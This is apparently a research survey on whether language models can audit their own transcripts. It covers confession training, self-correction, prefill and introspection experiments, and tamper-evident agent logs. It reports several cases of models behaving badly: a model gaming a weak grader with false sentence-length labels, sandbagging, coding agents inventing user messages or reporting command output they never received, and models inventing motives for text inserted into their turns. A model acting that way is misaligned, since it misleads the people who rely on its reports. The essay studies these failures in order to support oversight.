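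While SCoRe rewards correct answers, *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to reward honesty about wrong ones. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets another for the admission.

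OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its misbehavior.

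One experiment is close to a self-audit of corrupted text. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model that graded the answers was bad at counting. The trained model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader accepted these false labels, which are content the model itself corrupted. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate as training went on, until it admitted nearly every failure, even though the same weak grader scored them. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty was the easier way to earn reward for the confessions. Even a weak grader can check a confession that points to a particular miscounted sentence.

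The same post reports that when the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, where before it had often said it was unsure. Tests of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, were an exception, because the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

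Honesty training may also generalize beyond the cases it covers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

Confession training gives a model no way to recognize a fault it has missed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. The method cannot avoid this limit, because the grader has no answer key and rewards a well-supported account of what the model *believes* it did. If the model has misread a file that the grader can't see, a sincere but false confession gets the same reward as a true one. Mason and Anand's supervisor, who could not check a citation, had the same problem.

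A reply to Barak and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, argues that an admission is easy to check because it identifies the fault, while a confession that everything is fine is as hard to check as the original answer. People who ask a model to audit itself will often be told that everything is fine.

### When a second look does harm

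An auditor can also raise false alarms, and a model that "corrects" a true statement adds a new error to the transcript. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change in 29 open models. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. A reviser that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 4% of right ones would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 63%, but would lower it from 90% to 89.4%, because a model at 90% has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

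On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Revision reduced accuracy for 20 of 28 models on that test, compared with 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. These counts are a rough guide because the models did not all run under the same settings. Prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer increased the harm more than the repairs.

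How easily a model can check the answer may matter most. Stav and colleagues gave five models a logic puzzle whose solution is hard to find but easy to verify. A second look removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model turned a right answer into a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases. On two sets of harder and more varied questions, the rate of such changes reached 13.25%. In a word game with no definite right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored worse as a result.

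In a transcript, a second look is likely to help a model check whether a sum is right, or whether the tests passed if their output is still there to read. A second look is riskier for judgments, such as whether a summary gave a fair impression of a long document.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek's chat model solved 94% of a set of mathematics problems but corrected only 16.7% of its errors when asked to verify its solutions. GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and corrected 26.8% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and corrected 29.1%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, which rereading does not reveal.

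The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. DeepSeek corrected 5 of only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors as deep or shallow, which assumes much of the ability that Li was testing.

Li found that GPT-3.5 identified 81.5% of its own wrong solutions as incorrect, while Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10.1% of its own. But Li did not report how often the models labeled correct solutions as incorrect, and a model that labeled every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. Claude's higher correction rate, despite its poor detection, suggests that it often fixed errors by solving the problem again without detecting the mistake in its first solution. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

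Outside feedback remains safer than self-correction. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* compares published results in arithmetic, common sense, planning and coding. In every case it lists, a sound checker or a stronger source of feedback improved on the baseline. Self-correction without outside feedback had mixed results and often made performance worse.

### Models that admit to the least

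Those studies mostly concern answers to problems. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, came closer to testing whether models can identify what they made up. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and asked for a piece of personal writing, such as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. Each model then extracted every claim about the user from its own text and classified it as stated, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication. An independent judge, Claude Opus 4.7, classified the claims by the same scheme. It agreed with a human annotator on whether a claim went too far in 95% of a sample of 400 claims.

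By the judge's count, every model went beyond the evidence in 35% to 49% of its claims. The models' own counts varied far more widely, and tended to run in the opposite direction:

| Model | Unsupported claims, by its own audit | Unsupported claims, by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
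| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two counts was −0.60, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. With so few models, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to slightly above zero. Sun and colleagues think the models differ mainly in strictness. Qwen3-8B labels nearly everything a reasonable inference, while Kimi K2.5 rejects claims that the judge accepts, so a company that chose the model with the cleanest self-report would probably choose badly.

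The audit was useful for comparing texts by the same model. For 9 of the 12 models, the self-reported rate separated the more heavily invented texts from the rest with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer about the user and cite evidence for each inference, the judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences. That rate is not directly comparable to the one for dating profiles, because writing a profile almost requires invention. Still, the models could evidently tell what three facts supported when the task required them to cite those facts. A user who suspects an invention would do better to ask for the line in the transcript that supports each claim than to ask how much the model made up.

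Models' reports about their general habits, made without a particular text to inspect, are even weaker. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behavior and found almost no relation, with a mean score of 0.04, where 0 means no relation. A generic description did better, at 0.16. A model given a record of its own past behavior reached 0.19, but a separate analyst with the same record reached 0.28. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of their own verbosity did not predict how many words they wrote.

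### Errors that a second look can't reach

The argument that models can check their work but lack the habit is strong where the transcript contains the information needed to check a claim and the model knows how to use it. Adding the word "Wait", training models to reason and demanding evidence all lead models to make checks they otherwise omit. Such methods could have helped in some of the incidents with coding agents. If the transcript is blank where a command's output should be, a model with a better habit of checking could notice that it had reported results it never received. If the harness correctly labeled an invented message as the assistant's, training might teach the model to read that label before saying who sent the message.

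None of these experiments tested whether a model knows who wrote a passage. Tsui explicitly limits the conclusions to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. In the main experiment, a model with perfect knowledge of authorship would have objected that it never wrote "The answer is 3", and that objection would have earned no credit on the benchmark.

In the relabeling experiment, Chen and colleagues copied a wrong step from the model's thoughts into a user message. The model became better at spotting the bad arithmetic, but the transcript became less accurate because it now attributed to a user something no user had said. "Please deploy" is already stored under the user's label, so relabeling it this way would change nothing. It also contains no arithmetic to redo, and if the model reread it after the word "Wait", it would find the same label.

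A confession would have the same problem. It begins with a list of the instructions the model was supposed to follow. If the transcript contains an invented instruction to publish, labeled as the user's, an honest model would list it and report that it had complied.

Barak and colleagues raise one possibility that could help a model identify which text it wrote. A model that confesses in the same session can draw on the internal states it computed while generating its earlier reasoning and answer, which an outside monitor doesn't have. They had not yet tested whether confessions are more accurate about on-policy text, which the model generated itself, than about off-policy text from a different model.

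## The view that models have internal evidence of what they wrote

If a model's internal states while it writes contain some trace of what it was about to write, the model could compare that trace with the text now in its turn and disown whatever doesn't match. This would let it judge authorship without relying on role labels. Researchers have tested the idea mostly by prefilling a model's turn with text it didn't write and seeing whether it objects.

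### A word put in the model's mouth

Others have built on an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

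A model could reach that verdict by rereading the sentence, recomputing what it would have answered, and finding that "bread" is unlikely. Or it could consult the stored prediction of its answer that it made before the word appeared, which Lindsey calls the model's "intention". To find out which method a model uses, an experimenter has to change the earlier states while leaving the text alone.

Concept injection changes a model's internal states without changing the text it reads. The experimenter records the model's states just before it responds to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average of its states for the same request about other words. The resulting list of numbers, called a vector, represents the concept of bread. Adding this vector to the model's states while it reads something else pushes the model toward that concept.

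Lindsey added the bread vector at the words of the original sentence, before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In 50 pairs of sentences and forced words, injecting the concept of the forced word made the model call its answer an accident less often than it did with no injection or with an unrelated word injected. Injecting the concept after the forced word, while the model read the question about the accident, had no similar effect. If the vector had only made the model more favorable to bread when it gave its verdict, the later injection should have worked too. The verdict therefore seems to depend partly on internal states from before the forced word.

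The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable.

G. and Lindsey got a similar result without an artificial vector by overwriting a model's stored states. They paired an open-ended prompt with one that asked for a particular topic, such as haggis. When a model answered the open-ended prompt freely, it correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. The researchers then replaced the states it had stored for the user's message with those from the haggis prompt, and it reported a prefill, although it had written the whole answer itself. Conversely, a model that had correctly objected to a prefilled answer about haggis stopped objecting once its stored states came from the haggis prompt. The swap also worked after the answer was finished, so the model must compare its answer with the stored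 states when someone asks, just before it gives its verdict.

In an ordinary session, nobody swaps a model's states. The states depend only on the text, as the argument about stored states showed, so the "intention" is what the model predicts from the words so far. The check compares a passage with what the model *would* have written at that point, which provides evidence of authorship but not a memory of writing. A model using this check would identify someone else's words as its own if they were close enough to the prediction, and could fail to recognize its own words if the software had happened to pick an unlikely token.

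*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a study of fictional characters, fits this account. The study had a model write in various personas and then asked it, in its usual role as the assistant, whether it had written each text. The more surprising a persona's text was to the assistant, the less often it claimed to be the author (correlation −0.81).

### The objection that models only detect oddities

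Critics reply that such results may show only that a model can tell when something is odd. The dispute began with another experiment, in which Lindsey told models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The released Claude models almost never reported an injection when there was none.

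Singh and colleagues point out that in this design, "my states were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected. To separate the two, they added trials in which they left the states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Open models often reported an injection anyway, so Singh and colleagues concluded that these models confuse altered states with manipulated input. They also argue that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The program might be accurate, but it would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

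In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable responses, depending on the layer at which they injected the concept, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". The models apparently detected that something had happened without identifying the concept, and then guessed.

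Injection also made Qwen agree to some strange claims, such as feeling as though it had hands, which it reported in 29% of trials at one setting. But it reported injected thoughts more often than that, and Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively conclude that open models seem able to introspect. They disagree with Singh and colleagues partly about what counts as introspection. Lederman and Mahowald include the detection of an internal anomaly, while Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the state as its own.

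*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts, and ruled out the explanation that injection simply makes models more inclined to answer yes. One set of internal features produces "No" by default, and another set, which responds to injected vectors, suppresses the first. Models had this ability only after chat training, specifically the kind that shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same request. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) moved the injection while keeping the visible text fixed, and found a causal link between the altered states and the model's reports. These results show that the detector is real and internal, though it may still be detecting only an anomaly.

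The prefill experiments provide the best reply to the critics. When Lindsey added a vector matching the forced word to a model's states, the model produced fewer objections. A general detector of oddities should have produced more, because adding a foreign vector should make the states odder. G. and Lindsey could also produce or remove an objection by swapping stored states, without changing the text. In both cases, the model's response depended on whether particular earlier states agreed with particular later words.

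An odd word in the transcript is also not enough to make a model report an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the experiment with an out-of-place word such as "Bread." When they injected nothing, neither model ever reported an injection.

The reply rebuts the claim that models notice only general strangeness. It is less useful for an audit, because models are still detecting a kind of anomaly, a mismatch between the text and what they were going to write. If a model was going to write an invention, that invention produces no such mismatch.

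### Evidence that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also have internal evidence and fail to report it. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied noticing an injection, the intermediate layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. Later layers then suppressed the signal. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from zero to 7.3%. Chat training may have taught these models to deny having any inner states as well as to refuse requests.

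*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a more extreme gap. The researchers gave a model an internal "pain" state that changed its behavior and that they could still read at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. But when they simply asked about it in many different ways, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

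The same gap between what models represent and what they answer may affect judgments of authorship. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines this gap using the question of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. It notes that models judge poorly when asked directly, and that their errors lean toward one answer, which differs from model to model. The paper hypothesizes that chat training leaves most of a model's internal representations intact but changes how the model turns them into answers.

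If so, an outsider who reads the model's states may learn more than a user who asks the model. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) take this approach in *LLM Self-Recognition*. They shift a model's states in a random but fixed direction while it writes, which leaves a faint watermark in the text. A separate detector then finds the watermark in the states of a model that reads the text, with over 98% accuracy. But someone has to install both the watermark and the detector before the session starts, so the method doesn't help a model that has only its transcript.

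*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook survey, calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states mixed. As evidence for such access, it cites a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, which appeared to use information that its behavior alone didn't supply. As evidence against, it cites models whose judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

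### How often models notice a prefill

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice insertions that are longer and more natural than a stray word. They did so because many safety tests insert text into a model's turn and assume that the model takes it for its own.

Wang and colleagues wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful content because a model may reject it for being harmful without realizing that someone else inserted it. They asked each question in seven phrasings and kept those that a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Then they inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer into its reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model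 whether it had written all of its previous text, allowing only the answers "me" and "not me".

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported tampering in an unaltered conversation. Under these conditions, a report of tampering from this model was therefore good evidence that tampering had occurred, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that the conversation was unaltered. The model did worst when the insertion was a complete earlier reply, which of the three kinds of insertion is the most similar to a dubious passage further up a long transcript. Several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the insertions.

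Claude can do better than these figures suggest. With the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It also did better when they let it think before answering, or when they explained how insertions work and what to look for. But asking "was every word in your previous turns actually written by you?", the wording closest to what a suspicious user might type, worked less well than the standard question in every comparison.

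The 95% figure may owe much to how the researchers presented the inserted text. They couldn't insert it into Claude's real hidden reasoning, so they put it in a visible block marked as thinking at the start of the answer. In 97% of the cases where Claude flagged inserted reasoning and explained why, it cited an unusual structure, mostly the visible marker, which it seldom writes when answering casual questions.

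Noticing an insertion was also only weakly correlated with resisting it (0.08 across all models and conditions). Wang and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it returned to its usual preference, whatever it said about authorship. When the insertion was at the start of the answer, Claude flagged it but still went along with it in 28% of cases. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, in 28% of cases Claude returned to its usual preference but then said that it had written everything.

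In one such case, the inserted reply praised open-plan offices. Claude changed its answer to a private nook and explained that its first answer had "leaned toward what sounds good socially", inventing a motive for a choice it never made. The explanation added a false statement to the transcript, and a model auditing the transcript later could take it as confirmation that Claude had written the inserted reply.

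On more serious questions, about ethics and its own goals, Claude resisted 86.8% of the insertions in its reasoning, up from 48.7% on the harmless questions, but its accuracy at detecting them fell almost to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the inserted text its own mistake, and it almost never denied writing it. That would satisfy a user who cares only about the final answer, but a user who asks who wrote the passage would get the wrong answer.

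In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the assistant's replies in ordinary conversations with text from elsewhere and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced reply without being asked, and they seldom did. When asked, Opus 4.6 distinguished original replies from replacements with a score of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Style, stray formatting and success

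In the preference experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the standard insertions itself, in a separate session where the researchers told it which option to argue for. It later had to recognize this text as foreign. When another model rephrased the text without changing the argument, the odds that Claude would flag it rose almost fivefold, but the rephrasing had essentially no effect on whether Claude resisted it. Wang and colleagues conclude that models detect insertions mainly by style and resist them mainly because they disagree with the content.

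They then made the style a closer match. Before Claude wrote the insertions, they showed it five of its own ordinary answers to imitate. Its ability to notice the results almost disappeared:

| Where the inserted text stood | Flagged, standard insertion | Flagged, imitating Claude's usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| At the start of its answer | 35% | 0% |
| As a complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

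This result is the most informative one for self-audit. If Claude had a private record of what it wrote, a better imitation should have been no harder to detect than the standard text, since Claude wrote neither during the session. Instead, detection depended on how much the text differed from Claude's usual style, and content that Claude corrupted itself is written in that style.

At the other extreme, models easily detected insertions in an absurd style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly every insertion rewritten in pirate dialect. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of those in all capitals but 95.7% of those in a cutesy internet slang full of lisps and stutters. Wang and colleagues warn that such text may also lead a model to role-play, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

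In more realistic work, models used clues that had little to do with authorship. The researchers' test software had accidentally added hidden formatting tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its verdicts, and removing them substantially changed how often it attributed the messages to itself. Such evidence, like the stray tags that Cursor's agent copied, disappears once someone fixes the formatting.

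Success can also mislead models about authorship. Wang and colleagues showed models records of agents working on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to identify the work as their own when the agent had solved the problem, so their answers partly reflected whether the work succeeded, not just who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work, even though it had scored best at telling original replies from replacements in ordinary conversations. An auditor that disowns everything will catch every insertion, but its verdicts carry no information because they don't depend on who wrote the text.

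Opus 4.5 was also inconsistent. It did well on the coding records but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. A score from one setting is therefore a poor guide to another. The coding agents that invented user messages worked in long sessions with many tool calls, so results about games and offices may not apply to them.

### Models that say they meant it

Open models have done no better when the inserted text led them into something harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote the start of each model's answer to a request it would normally refuse, let the model continue, and then asked it, as Lindsey had, whether it had meant to say that. When the inserted text had changed whether the model refused, the models said an average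 of 25.3% of the time that they had intended the response.

To allow for models that claim every response as their own, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the rate at which each model claimed prefilled responses from the rate at which it claimed its normal ones. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 points, claiming about 87% of its normal responses and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. The smallest models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, showed little or no gap, and some claimed the prefilled responses more often than their normal ones.

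Qwen3-14B's answers depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, it almost always said no, whether or not they had. The model would thus deny having meant a response and also deny that anyone had interfered with it, as if it had produced the response by accident. Claude similarly called inserted text a mistake. This suggests that saying "I didn't mean that" is different from saying "I didn't write that".

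The question is also somewhat unfair, because the model wrote most of each response itself, continuing from the inserted opening. A model that said it had meant the response was therefore wrong only about the opening.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the source of the signal. When models rejected a response, they mostly cited safety rules. Removing the internal direction that produces refusals shrank the gap almost to zero, although removing a random direction often narrowed it too. The models seem to have inferred from the content that they would not normally help with such a request. That inference is sensible, but it would not help detect a made-up test result or a misquoted file, which contain nothing a model would refuse to write.

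Training improved the models' answers about intention but not their answers about tampering. In most models, it also made harmful prefills more likely to succeed.

### Finding the altered part of a story

A user often wants to know which passage is wrong, not just whether something is. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*. One model wrote a story, either that model or a different one changed part of it, and the first model then had to identify the changed part. The study covered six leading models and 36,000 stories.

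The models located the changes more often than chance, but their accuracy varied greatly with the pairing of author and editor. Some editors had an obvious style, and one model might recognize another's edits more easily than the other way round. Accuracy fell as the stories grew longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

Both limits matter for a transcript, because a long session with a coding agent contains far more text than a short story, and much of it is tool output. Zhu and colleagues also set an easier task than a real audit. Every story had an altered part, so the model only had to find it, whereas a model asked "Did you make that up?" must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong.

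### Foreign text and false text

All of these experiments on models' own turns test whether a model can spot text that came from outside. In most of the incidents with coding agents, the model had written the problematic text itself. Correctly recognizing such text as its own would not help the model determine whether it is true.

Suppose that a model had perfect knowledge of which words it had written. What that knowledge would reveal depends on the label under which the words are stored:

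| Passage in the transcript | Correct answer about authorship | Does the answer expose an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's words in the model's turn | The model did not write it | Yes, the label is wrong |
| The model's false statement in its own turn | The model wrote it | No |
| The model's misquotation of a file in its own turn | The model wrote it | No |
| The model's invented message under the user's label | The model wrote it | Yes, the label is wrong |

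Text that a model did not write can also be true. In Anthropic's example about the ant, a model with perfect knowledge of what it wrote would label the developer's opening words as not its own, and a user who took that label as a sign of falsehood would reject a correct answer.

Internal evidence could help most with the case in the table's last row. If a harness had stored "please deploy" as a user message, a model that recognized the words as its own could expose the error despite the label. The experiments on prefill test only the reverse case, where the model's turn contains words the model didn't write.

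The check against prior intention also looks badly suited to the task. After generating a question about whether to commit some changes, a model will probably predict an answer like "Yes, please commit". That prediction would match the message equally well whether the model or the user wrote it.

Even a flawless check of whether a model wrote a passage would not catch false statements in the model's own turn. Suppose a model reports the output of a command that never ran. The report matches what the model's internal states predicted beforehand, the style is the model's own, and no one has inserted anything. The report would pass the check, and the model could truthfully say that it had written every word and had meant to. The evidence against the report is elsewhere in the transcript, where the command's output should appear but is missing.

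## The view that only an independent record can settle the question

A user could easily expose an invented command result by comparing it with a separate copy of the command's actual output, as long as the model could not write or change that copy. This engineering answer to the self-audit problem follows a long-standing rule among security engineers that a person or machine able to write to a log cannot use that log to prove its own conduct.

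### Logs on a machine that an attacker may take over

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), consider a computer, such as an electronic wallet, that logs its own activity and that an attacker may one day take over. After the takeover, the attacker controls what the computer writes, and no cryptography can prevent this, so a logging method can protect only the entries made before the takeover.

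In their method, the computer starts with a secret key shared with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to compute a check value for each entry, then replaces the key with a new one derived from it and deletes the old one. Nobody can reverse the derivation, so an attacker who seizes the computer gets the current key but not the earlier ones. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first. The attacker can delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap when the two machines next connect.

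Schneier and Kelsey considered this a compromise for computers that are often offline. A computer with a fast, reliable connection should send each entry to the trusted machine as it creates it. Preventing deletion, as opposed to detecting it, takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. A coding agent that calls a model over the internet already has a connection, so its developers can usually have it send each entry to a trusted machine immediately.

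### A chain of four entries

Schneier and Kelsey's log also contains a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a public function such as SHA-256 computes from a text of any length. Changing one letter gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If m_i is the text of entry i, H is the function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, the fingerprint of entry i is:

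h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value, h_0, such as a row of zeros. A short agent session might produce this log:

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint | Computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User: "Fix the bug and run the tests." | h_1 | h_0 and entry 1 |
| 2 | Tool result: "3 tests failed." | h_2 | h_1 and entry 2 |
| 3 | Assistant: "All tests pass. Shall I deploy?" | h_3 | h_2 and entry 3 |
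| 4 | User: "No, wait until Friday." | h_4 | h_3 and entry 4 |

Suppose a forger changes entry 2 to "0 tests failed." A verifier who recomputes the entry's fingerprint gets a number different from the logged h_2, so the check fails at entry 2. If the forger also replaces h_2 with the new number, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because h_3 depends on the old h_2.

To hide the change, the forger must recompute h_2, h_3 and h_4. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do this, since H is public. Recomputing them won't work if the fingerprints also depend on a secret key that the forger lacks, or if someone has kept the original h_4 where the forger can't reach it.

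*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain with a secret key on agent logs of ten entries. It tried five kinds of tampering, including changing, removing and reordering entries, 100 times each. Verification caught all 500 attempts, but the removed entry always came from the middle of the log.

### Cutting off the end

If someone deletes entry 4 from the example, entries 1 to 3 still pass every check. The log now ends with the agent's question, and the user's refusal is gone. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genome designs, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. A verifier therefore can't distinguish a shortened log from one that was always short. The remedy is to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere the log's owner can't change them. Anyone who holds h_4 and the number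 4 will see that an entry is missing.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured this weakness on a synthetic log of 10,000 agent events. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed the tampering at every position except the last entry. The chain alone also failed to expose forks, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people, because each version is a valid chain by itself. When the system regularly published fingerprints on a public blockchain, comparing the versions with the published values exposed the fork in all ten trials.

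A fingerprint kept elsewhere protects only the entries that existed when someone saved it. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that verification will catch a log shorter than its last saved checkpoint, but entries added since then can vanish unnoticed. The paper's system saves a checkpoint after every round of the agent's loop, so at most one round is unprotected.

### Short proofs from long logs

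Checking one entry in a plain hash chain against the latest fingerprint requires processing every entry after it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimated that this might take 800 MB of data for a random event in a log of 80 million events, whereas their own design needed 3 KB.

They used a version of the Merkle tree. The logger computes a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, then of each pair of those, until only one, the root, remains. For the four-entry session:

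- a, b, c and d are the fingerprints of entries 1 to 4.
- g = H(a || b) and h = H(c || d).
- root = H(g || h).

To prove that "3 tests failed" is in the log, the logger supplies the entry's text with a and h. The verifier computes b from the text, g from a and b, and then the root from g and h. If this root matches one the verifier already holds, the entry is genuine. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20.

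The tree also allows a short proof that nobody has changed earlier entries. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. The old root is the fingerprint of the new tree's left half, so the logger only has to supply one more fingerprint, covering the three new entries. If combining the two gives the new root, the first four entries haven't changed.

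*RFC 9162* defines version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. The logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a certificate to an impostor, but a website's owner can watch them for certificates they never requested. Similarly, an agent's user may be the only person who knows they never sent a particular message.

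Both designs still reveal tampering only if people examine the log and compare what they see. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different clients. Crosby and Wallach therefore have auditors exchange the roots they have received, and assume that at least one auditor is honest.

### An intact log of something false

All these methods protect a log from later changes, but not from an entry that was false from the start. In a 2006 email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey warned that the method does not help if the machine is already untrustworthy when it makes an entry. Crosby and Wallach also concede that a malicious client could insert garbage.

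The main objection to relying on a log is that an entry can be wrong when it is recorded. If the model writes "please deploy" and the harness files it under "user", a hash chain preserves the wrong label. A verifier can then prove that nobody has changed the entry, which may lead people to trust the label more than they should.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the problem using Aider, a popular coding agent. They gave Aider's harness a hash chain over its own record, then made the harness write a false record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

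Harnesses also omit things without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5 lacked calls that the model had made. These records looked complete and would have passed a hash-chain check.

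Dai and colleagues also had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it. The other 13 had no such log.

### A second writer

Dai and colleagues propose a ledger that the harness cannot write to. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so separate software records both. It logs each request to the model and each reply, along with every process that starts and every file that changes on the computer. An auditor's software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger is an omission, and anything only in the harness's record is a fabrication or an alteration.

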